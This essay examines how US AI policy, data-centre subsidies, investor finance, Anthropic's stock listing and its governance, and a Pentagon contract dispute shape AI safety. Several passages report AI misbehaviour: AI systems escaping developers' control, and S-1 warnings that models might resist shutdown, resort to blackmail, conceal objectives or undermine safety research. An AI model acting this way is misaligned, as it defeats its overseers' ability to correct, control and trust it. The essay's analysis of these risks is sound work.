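The language of security arguably saved the American institute, which was in a weak position in early 2025. It had narrowly escaped deep cuts by Musk's cost-cutting team, and Trump had revoked the executive order that gave it much of its work. Many Republicans thought "AI safety" was a polite name for left-wing social policy. But some conservatives already saw value in its tests. While Biden was still president, an article in City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, attacked his AI rules but praised the institute's evaluations. It argued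 that government should concentrate on understanding AI, including how hostile states might use it and how the United States could.

A Republican who rejected all of Biden's policy on bias could accept that argument, which probably helped the institute survive. The new name can't explain its survival by itself, because the institute escaped the cuts before Lutnick renamed it. The renamed centre also attracted support in Congress. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and so make it harder for a later administration to close (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

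The American centre has survived, but it receives only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The British institute faced no comparable threat of closure, so the need to survive does little to explain its shift to security. The British government may have wanted to stay on good terms with Washington, or may have thought that security was the more useful job.

Evidence that security narrowed the institutes' work is stronger, though it varies by subject. Chemical risks remain on the American agenda. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a test developed with CAISSI that has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested were right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models that identified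 a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases.

The June order is much narrower than the centre's own work because its test covers only cyber capabilities. The test may show whether a model could break into a company's network if told to, but not whether it would try without being told. That second question had become urgent by the autumn of 2026, after several reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control. A model could fall below the NSA's threshold for hacking and still deceive or disobey the people running it, and the order would not bring it to the government's attention.

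## Data centres, energy and public support for AI companies

While the US government was spending $10 million a year on testing frontier models, AI companies were asking it for far more help with the data centres used to train them. The companies argue that safety requires staying ahead in AI. Staying ahead takes computing power, which needs electricity and land, and developers can't use either without permits and a great deal of money. The companies therefore ask for faster environmental reviews or cheaper loans, which a company with no interest in safety would also ask for.

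### From a lead to a power line

The 32,000 chips in the earlier example would draw about 45 megawatts if each needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. In March 2025, when the White House was collecting advice for an AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) told it that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, over a hundred times the power in that example. The company suggested a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by the same year.

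Four months later, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) moved both figures to 2028. The company now expected American developers to need a combined 20–25 gigawatts for training, and at least as much again to run models for customers. A one-year slip is small for an AI forecast but awkward for grid planners, because a new transmission line can take ten years or more.

OpenAI's submission, signed by Lehane (2025), linked the lead to construction: "Sustaining America's lead on AI means building the necessary infrastructure". Lehane mentioned technical standards to keep AI safe, but he didn't suggest that American developers would ever give up part of their lead to be more cautious. He wanted "democratic AI" to prevail over Chinese AI. Anthropic kept more of the original argument, asking the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute and saying that developers should have to test their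 models if evidence showed critical risks to national security.

In a second letter, on 27 October, Lehane (2025) warned of an "electron gap". China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, so he proposed a US target of 100 gigawatts a year. The comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage, because most of its new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum. The new capacity also supplies the whole Chinese economy, so the total is a poor guide to how much power AI developers will get.

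### What the state can offer

| Instrument | Dated case |
|---|---|
| Faster permits | 23 July 2025: Trump issues an order on federal permits for data centres |
| Federal land | 24 July 2025: the Energy Department selects four of its sites for data centres and power plants |
| Projects with state backing | 21 January 2025: Trump announces Stargate at the White House; 24 November 2025: he orders the Genesis Mission |
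| Equity stakes | August 2025: the government takes about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel |
| Government purchases | July 2025: the Pentagon announces contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI |

A permit costs the government little and can save a developer years. Federal agencies normally have to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. A "categorical exclusion" lets them skip the detailed study for a type of project that rarely does significant harm, and both the administration and OpenAI wanted more exclusions for data centres. Anthropic pointed out that building on federal land would also avoid years of state and local zoning decisions. When the Energy Department asked for ideas on using land next to its laboratories, OpenAI (2025) made a much broader political argument, that AI was "too powerful a technology to be led and shaped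 by autocrats".

Stargate and the Genesis Mission both have presidential backing, but only the Genesis Mission is a government programme. Stargate is a private building programme led by OpenAI with partners including SoftBank and Oracle. By October 2025 it had six announced sites with nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity, at a cost of more than $400 billion over three years. Trump endorsed it and promised to help with permits. The Genesis Mission directs the Energy Department to connect the computers and scientific data of its national laboratories and use them to train AI for research.

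Government purchases can also help developers raise money, since a developer can borrow against a long government contract. In his March submission, Lehane asked the government to commit to buying computing power, partly to "signal to markets that the demand will be there". Anthropic proposed that officials identify every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to each one.

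### Safety and building in the AI Action Plan

Trump presented the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It recommends over 100 actions. A guide by the law firm Davis Polk, also titled *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), counts about 30 in the infrastructure section. The plan's introduction says the country must "Build, Baby, Build!" The infrastructure section recommends the exclusions described above, a nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act and more federal land for data centres. It also calls for a stronger grid and high-security data centres for military and intelligence agencies.

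The plan includes more safety research than the slogan suggests. *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reproduces the plan's admission that the inner workings of frontier AI are "poorly understood". Officials proposed that the Pentagon's research agency lead a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), controlling AI systems and making them harder to attack. Safety researchers had wanted such work for years. The plan's reason for it is that the armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

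The plan confirms CAISI's role in testing frontier models and directs agencies to prepare for AI failures that could disrupt vital services. But its strictest safety rule applies to laboratories rather than AI companies. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen sequences and customers, and the government would enforce this requirement rather than rely on voluntary assurances. The plan places no comparable duty on developers of models that could help design a pathogen. It would also discourage state regulation by recommending that agencies give less AI-related funding to states whose AI rules might make the money less effective.

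In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for building infrastructure and for safety testing, and noted that many of the recommendations reflected its own March submission. This overlap is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the plan, because the administration had made energy a priority on its first day. Anthropic also asked for strict export controls and for standards that would make AI development more transparent, both of which it considered missing from the plan.

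### The argument over a federal backstop

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would make it possible to finance chips for data centres. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly." The exchange appears in a letter to Sam Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee. Warren (2026) later asked Altman to rule out a bailout.

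Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't. The lender takes less risk and so charges less interest. On a loan of $10 billion, cutting the interest rate from 9% to 6% would save the borrower $300 million a year. The government may never pay anything, but if the company fails, taxpayers cover the loss. Loans for chips are risky because a new generation can sharply reduce the value of the old one within a few years.

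Friar retracted the remark the same day. "I used the word 'backstop' and it muddies the point," she wrote, as quoted in Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025). On 6 November David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed. Hours later Altman posted that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025). Officials then told reporters that the administration had no plans for a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

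Altman's denial was narrower than it sounded. Ten days before he made it, OpenAI had asked the administration to work with Congress on extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. Warren puts the credit at 35%. At that rate, it would be worth $140 billion if all of Stargate's planned $400 billion qualified, and $35 billion if a quarter did. OpenAI had also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees, though these were for manufacturers of products such as transformers and cables.

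Warren blurred that distinction. In a letter to Sacks published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she described the proposed guarantees as a way to prop up OpenAI's "risky investments in commercial data centers". The October letter doesn't fully support that description. She later argued, more convincingly, that OpenAI, having committed to spend about $1.4 trillion, could reject a guarantee for itself and still gain enormously from support for the whole industry.

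It is unclear whether the government would let OpenAI fail. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argued that the technology industry has no equivalent of the banks that were too big to fail, and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. Sacks's reasoning works well if one company collapses while its rivals are healthy, but less well if the companies have all borrowed on the same forecast of demand and that forecast is wrong.

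### OpenAI's new social contract

OpenAI went beyond tax credits in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals published in 2026. Safety is explicit here. The document warns of misuse in cybersecurity and biology and of "the loss of alignment or control over increasingly powerful systems", and concludes that the country needs new institutions. But many of the proposals concern the distribution of wealth. They include:

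- a public wealth fund, started with money from companies and government, that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth;
- a "Right to AI", meaning free or cheap access to a basic level of the technology;
- a shift in taxation from wages towards corporate profits and capital gains;
- unemployment benefits and other aid that would expand automatically when measures of disruption passed a set level, and shrink again afterwards.

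*Welcome to the Machine*, by Clyde Wayne Crews for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, attacks public support for AI companies from the free-market right. Crews thinks the most imminent danger is the "entanglement of government and industry". In his view, subsidies and partnerships favour a few dominant companies, while smaller ones struggle with the paperwork. Government also uses AI, including for surveillance, and he trusts it less than he trusts private firms. He doubts that temporary benefits would ever end, and he suspects that businesses benefit from talk of crisis.

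Crews wants Washington to override excessive state regulation and make sure data centres get the power they need. He would leave much of the risk to contracts and private insurance. This approach is hard to apply to the catastrophes that worry safety researchers, such as an engineered pandemic. Insurers have no record of past losses from which to price one, and no AI company could pay for the damage. Crews also claims that regulation made the electricity and aviation industries brittle, which is hard to square with commercial flight's safety record. His suspicion of subsidies is more persuasive, because a company can be right that AI is dangerous and still be a poor judge of how much public money it should receive.

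### Too important to fail

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, voiced a similar suspicion from the left. It argues that talk of an arms race with China helps American AI companies gain state patronage, present any attempt to regulate them as harmful to the nation, and become too strategically important to fail. According to AI Now, industry had used the threat of China against privacy and antitrust bills since the mid-2010s, and the same threat later became a justification for subsidies, investment and export controls.

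AI Now traces this policy to the Biden administration, which attached some conditions, such as security measures and renewable energy. Trump then removed conditions and increased support. The institute also acknowledges that an arms race does not benefit every company, since export controls reduced Nvidia's sales.

The claim about regulation has good support in OpenAI's own submission. Lehane proposed exempting companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government from state rules on the security of frontier models, and he argued that such rules helped China. He was asking, on national security grounds, to replace a legal duty with a voluntary one. The claim about failure has much weaker support. In the one public test so far, an OpenAI executive mentioned a guarantee and the administration rejected it within two days. Strategic importance can also lead the government to restrict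 a company, as when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models.

Supporters of domestic construction argue that, whatever the health of any one company, developers who can't get power at home will build abroad, where the host government will have physical access to their machines. Anthropic warned in March 2025 that authoritarian governments were already offering cheap energy, and that moving model weights there would risk theft or coercion. The Institute for Progress made a similar case for building large AI sites in the United States, proposing that the federal government help developers in return for stronger security.

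This is a good argument for building at home, and safety researchers have their own reasons to want weights protected. But a data centre in Texas is still vulnerable to remote hackers and to its own employees, so the argument supports aid with security conditions much better than aid without them. The Action Plan promised to help companies protect their technology. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security thought that this help should extend to the owners of data centres and that mandatory requirements might eventually be necessary.

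The people making the argument have also been inconsistent about location. The Trump administration announced large AI deals with Gulf states in 2025. OpenAI urged construction in the United States but also started a programme to help other countries build data centres in exchange for their investment in Stargate, as OpenAI (2025) told the Energy Department.

### Who controls the grid

States and utilities make many of the decisions about connecting data centres to the grid, so federal support alone is not enough. Lehane acknowledged in March 2025 that disputes over which customers would pay for the new equipment could delay construction. OpenAI has since said that its data centres can use less power when demand peaks, which would reduce the need for new power plants if they do so.

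Washington has limited influence over data centres' access to the grid in Texas, which hosts Stargate's main site, in Abilene. In October 2025 Lehane called the state's grid operator a model because it let new projects connect before all the upgrades were finished, but in August 2026 the state paused grid approvals for data centres. The national connection rules that OpenAI had welcomed would be of little use there, because most of Texas runs on a grid that federal regulators largely don't control.

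Emily Kilcrease, a colleague of Egan's, warned that tariffs on imported equipment could cancel out the benefit of faster permits. Egan added that the president was nearing the limit of what he could do by executive order, and that opponents could still delay large energy projects in court.

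## How investors and stock markets became part of the safety case

Private investors have paid for most of the data centres that frontier developers use, and what they expect in return affects how fast the developers work. Anthropic argues that it should build frontier models because its safety researchers need to study them. Such models cost far more than donors will give, so the company has to raise money from investors, who provide it only if they expect the company to grow. To grow, it must keep selling better models than its rivals, which means training the next one soon. The safety researchers then have to keep up with a schedule that depends largely on competition for customers.

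The next model usually costs more than the last, so the company soon has to raise money again. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Eyes IPO for Frontier AI Funding* paraphrases Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, as saying that the cost of training is the main reason for considering a public offering. A founder who cared only about safety could follow this reasoning and end up running one of the fastest-growing companies in the world.

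### OpenAI restructures twice

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with no shares to sell. In March 2019 it set up a company under the non-profit's control, explaining that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. Investors could buy stakes in the company, but OpenAI capped their profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had invested a total of $13.75 billion by late 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*.

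The cap had a safety purpose, because an investor who reached it would gain nothing from further growth. But very few investments return 100 times the money, and investors who had not reached the cap still had the usual reasons to want the company to hurry.

In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the company depended on people and money that could go elsewhere.

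OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Investors had pressed for the change. SoftBank, which led a funding round of up to $40 billion that year, could have cut its commitment to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of December.

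The OpenAI Foundation still appoints the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also obtained safety conditions before they allowed the restructuring. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model. Most companies give no one outside management such explicit power over releases, but Sam Altman's return as chief executive days after the board fired him in 2023 is a reason to doubt that directors could easily use it against a determined chief executive.

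### Cloud companies as investors and suppliers

Some of Anthropic's early money came from people connected with effective altruism. Moskovitz invested in the first round, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a prominent donor to the movement, bought a stake in 2021. After FTX went bankrupt, its estate sold the stake, roughly 8% of Anthropic, for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

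Larger sums came from companies with computing power to sell. By late 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google about $3 billion, NDTV Profit reported. Amazon had also built Anthropic a network of data centres, and Google had agreed to supply it with a million specialised AI chips. In the third quarter of 2025 Amazon recorded a pretax gain of $9.5 billion on its stake because Anthropic's value had risen.

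A year later, each company's stake was worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal. Anthropic had meanwhile promised to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, "regardless of actual usage". The spending figures come from a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's prospectus.

Part of what Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic comes back to them as cloud sales. The arrangement gives Anthropic computing power that it would struggle to obtain otherwise, but if demand for AI is weaker than expected, Amazon and Google could lose an investment and a major customer at the same time. The arrangement also makes caution more expensive, because Anthropic has to pay for the computers even if it delays the model it meant to train on them.

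### A forecast that became a fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner turned a forecast about dangerous AI into an investment strategy. In *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2030 a single training cluster might cost a trillion dollars and use more than a fifth of America's electricity. Anyone who believed this in 2024 had reason to buy shares in chipmakers or power companies, because chips and electricity would become scarce.

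His fund, which shares the essays' name, did roughly that. It invested in semiconductor, infrastructure and power companies and a few start-ups, including Anthropic, and planned smaller bets against industries that AI might leave behind. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year.

These returns support Aschenbrenner's prediction about spending. They are little evidence for or against his prediction that AI systems may become too hard to control, because chip and power companies can prosper whether or not it is true. The fund also gives him a financial interest in the rapid build-up that he had described as dangerous. He published the essays before the fund became known, so this interest is weak evidence that he wrote them to make money. But his investors could now lose a lot of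 money if a government slowed AI development for safety reasons.

### Anthropic sells shares to the public

An S-1 is the registration document that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and published the document on 26 October. On 18 November it set the price at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. The company and its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that investors wanted more shares than were on offer, despite talk of an AI bubble.

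Trading began the next day at $111.50. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares, which took the total to $93.5 billion. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought a further $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale, according to the closing announcement from Anthropic (2026).

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which counts shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors pay that much only for a company they expect to become far larger. If they later paid only ten times revenue, Anthropic would have to more than double its sales to keep the same value.

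Anthropic's shares ended their first day at around $97 but had fallen to $82 before the market opened on 24 November, amid a wider fall in technology stocks, according to *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). Nasdaq has said that Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, so funds that track the index will have to buy its shares. *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (NDTV Profit, 2026) puts the assets of such products at over $800 billion. Many people will then own a little of Anthropic through their savings without having chosen to, and a government that wants to slow AI development may have to consider their losses too.

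### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second. It had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). At the third-quarter rate, the company takes in about $67.8 billion a year, so the commitments equal:

$895.4 billion ÷ $67.8 billion ≈ 13.2 years of revenue

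The comparison isn't a forecast, because Anthropic's revenue has been growing very quickly and some of the payments aren't due until 2045. The payments due sooner are more informative. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that more than $450 billion is due by 2030. That is over $100 billion a year, so revenue has to grow by more than half to cover computing alone.

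Anthropic is in a better position than its reported losses suggest. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. The company had borrowed money that lenders could exchange for shares. As the shares rose in value, so did the amount Anthropic owed, and it had to record the increase as a loss. Its ordinary business made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

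Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly as much as it had ever raised. The offering and the private sale brought in about $118 billion more before fees. If Anthropic held back a new model for three months because of a failed safety test, about $17 billion in payments would fall due during the delay, assuming the payments due over the next year are spread evenly. The company could afford that several times over, and customers would still be paying for the older models. A two-year delay would be harder to afford, because the payments would continue and customers might move to a rival with a better model.

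The listing therefore makes a short delay easier to pay for, but the spending it supports makes sense only if Anthropic keeps growing.

### Danger as a risk to investors

The risk section fills 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's S-1, by CBS News' count. Much of it covers matters that any technology company would mention, but the unusual part concerns what Anthropic's own products might do. The company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights two further warnings. Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Models have also become better at concealing their objectives, which may make it harder for the company to measure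 how safe they are.

A stock market is poorly suited to pricing the worst of these dangers. Mowshowitz joked that if Anthropic kills everyone, its shares and its bonds will perform identically. Let *p* be the probability that AI kills everyone, and suppose that otherwise a share pays *S* and a bond pays *B*. The expected payoffs are (1 − *p*)*S* and (1 − *p*)*B*, so *p* does not affect which investment is better.

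An investor who considers only money could even prefer the more dangerous choice. Suppose a cautious plan doubles the investor's money with a 10% risk of extinction, and a faster plan multiplies it by 2.2 with an 11% risk. The cautious plan has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the faster one 0.89 × 2.2 ≈ 1.96. Most people would be appalled at accepting an extra percentage point of extinction risk for a slightly higher return. Real shareholders have families and wouldn't all vote for the faster plan, but they would have no reason to reject it if they considered only the share price.

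Smaller disasters do affect the share price, because Anthropic would survive them and face lawsuits and new laws. Insurance would normally help with those costs, but Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

Anthropic also listed ways its own safety positions could hurt its business. It had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it told investors that the resulting dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the court cases ended. Customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) also quotes the company's warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". But hiding a known danger from shareholders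 is also a legal risk, and probably a worse one for a company that has just sold them $93.5 billion of stock.

### Who can decide what

Anthropic has divided votes among five classes of shares, described on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

| Holder | Shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Class T | Elects and removes a majority of the board, four of seven directors |
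| The seven founders | One Class F share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the choice of the other directors |
| Public shareholders | Class A | One vote per share |
| Business partners such as Google and Nvidia | Class N | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| Employees other than the founders | Class E | Only on certain limited matters |

The trustees are meant to be independent, with no financial interest in the company. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides. If the founders can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as all other votes, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Public shareholders could decide a general vote only in that case, and they have no say in the four directors whom the Trust elects.

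Public shareholders can vote, but in practice they will almost always lose. Michael Hiltzik went further in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), complaining that they would have "zero voice". The offering also made up only about 8% of outstanding shares, so the new shareholders would have had little power at first even under ordinary rules. The restrictions will matter more as early investors and employees sell their shares to the public.

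Legal 500 found that the Trust's power to elect most of the board was the main source of control in the first confidential draft. Anthropic later added the founders' Class F share, which has no fixed expiry date. Mowshowitz concluded from the final version that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust's power depends partly on the consent of the people it is supposed to oversee.

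### Could the Trust hold back a release?

Suppose Dario Amodei wants to release a model that Anthropic's safety staff think is dangerous. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust can't forbid the release or dismiss him. It can act only through the board, where the four directors it elects form a majority and could order a delay or replace him. If they refused, the Trust could replace those directors. All this takes time, and the trustees would first have to learn of the problem and understand it, by which point the launch may be only days away.

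In a similar case in February 2025, senior safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make a biological weapon without the right safeguards. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the release was days away and competitors were rushing out their own models. Anthropic released the model on 24 February. It is to the company's credit that the warning reached its chief executive, but the trustees would have had very little time to act if they had disagreed with him.

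The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. All three have run large organisations, and Narasimhan has experience of delaying a product until tests show it is safe. But none is a specialist in AI safety, so they would depend heavily on Anthropic's own staff to interpret test results. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety.

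The structure works much better if Amodei wants to delay a model and shareholders want it released. The shareholders can't replace the board, and Delaware law allows the directors of a public benefit corporation to put the public interest above profit. Anthropic also warned investors that its decisions might conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*), so shareholders who lose money because of a delay will find it hard to claim they weren't warned.

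The same law does little to stop a careless release. Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the public interest against profit, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A hospital that lost its records to an attack carried out with Claude couldn't sue on those grounds, though it might have other claims.

Anthropic's founders are therefore free to be cautious, but hardly anyone can force them to be. They have been cautious before. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race. He believed that Anthropic had missed the chance to release a product before ChatGPT as a result. At the time, the company had no public shareholders and no agreements to buy hundreds of billions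 of dollars' worth of computing.

The founders also have money at stake. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each holds more than 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces what they personally gain from growth. But they may still care very much about the value of their shares, because it determines how much they can give.

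### Amodei's pledge and its critics

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe and would remain under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, according to Hindustan Times. He argued that the offering had strengthened Anthropic's finances and therefore its resolve. The company's cash supports this argument, at least for short delays.

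The pledge goes further than the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in February, which doesn't commit the company to a delay if a rival without strong safeguards is close behind. It also goes further than the prospectus, from which Mowshowitz concluded in October that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Amodei had nevertheless called for slower development in an essay the month before. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

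Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic's business plan relied on using AI to research better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this. Anthropic admitted in the same filing that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Aschenbrenner had expected the stage when AI does AI research to be the most dangerous, and it is also when Anthropic is supposed to earn back what it has spent for its investors.

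David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI even though it admitted that safety might not keep up. He called this a governance problem that could affect society, which is a fair description given how little time the company's trustees have to act before a release. His criticism doesn't address Anthropic's claim that others would run the race without it. But if that is why Anthropic is taking part, investors need to know when it would stop, and the prospectus and the pledge suggest different answers.

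Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objected that a prospectus covers harm to other people only if it may cost shareholders money, a problem better governance wouldn't fix. He compared Anthropic's filing with a register of AI harms he had assembled with the charity Oxfam. The register includes a Polish doctor whose skills declined because he relied on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker whose job was to label disturbing content. Anthropic mentioned over-reliance on AI once and never mentioned the loss of skills. Chakravorti proposed that the company publish a "Public Risk Statement" about harm to people other than shareholders.

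His examples mostly involve other companies' systems, so Anthropic had no clear duty to put them in its own prospectus. The proposal is still useful, because Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. A report on harm would be most informative if someone outside the company checked it.

### OpenAI waits

In September 2026 Altman told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't go public that year. He cited the company's work on safety and said this was an "ill-advised moment" to list (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). He later said that Wall Street's short-term expectations might clash with slowdowns for safety, the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reported in *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı*. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from a similar concern, saying that public shareholders'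 money would make it easier to resist pressure.

Altman's explanation is plausible but convenient, because companies had other reasons to wait. Reena Aggarwal, a finance professor at Georgetown University, told Taube in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Oura Have Delayed Their IPOs* that volatile markets and high interest rates were to blame for several delayed offerings. Anthropic sold its shares above the proposed range, which suggests that OpenAI could have found buyers, though the fall below $83 within a week suggests that caution about the market would also have been sensible.

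By staying private, OpenAI avoids quarterly reports to the stock market and a share price that can fall on the day it announces a delay. But Microsoft and SoftBank still expect a return on their investments, and OpenAI has commitments of about $1.4 trillion to meet. Altman also said that OpenAI wouldn't stop developing frontier models, and that delaying the offering for too long could do harm too.

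## Security powers used against a safety-focused company

The Pentagon dispute that Anthropic described to its investors began over a fairly small contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay the company up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year, which is less than 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But the government could do more than stop buying from the company. In March 2026 the Trump administration used procurement law to exclude it from military work, and in June the administration used export law to restrict Anthropic's two newest models.

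### How AI developers came to work for the military

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" applications from its rules for users, though it kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that it could make exceptions to its rules for selected government agencies, for example to let them analyse foreign intelligence. That November it agreed with Amazon and the data company Palantir to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies, and Meta opened its Llama models to the same customers. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

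The argument for staying ahead made this shift easier for people who worried about safety. Amodei's "entente" of democracies would find it harder to become militarily superior if the most careful developers refused to supply it. Developers also had a financial motive, because many large companies work for the military and want Pentagon-approved software.

Google, OpenAI and xAI won Pentagon contracts as large as Anthropic's in the summer of 2025. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and was using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work. The details about Anthropic come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which is also the fullest public account of what followed.

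### Anthropic's two limits

Claude Gov had fewer restrictions than the commercial model. The military could use it for offensive cyber operations, for instance, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into the model.

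In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. Amodei said Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for weapons work in which a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have settled the company's concern about surveillance. For example, an agency may lawfully buy location records from data brokers, but until recently it didn't have enough people to read millions of them.

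On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too.

### The ultimatum

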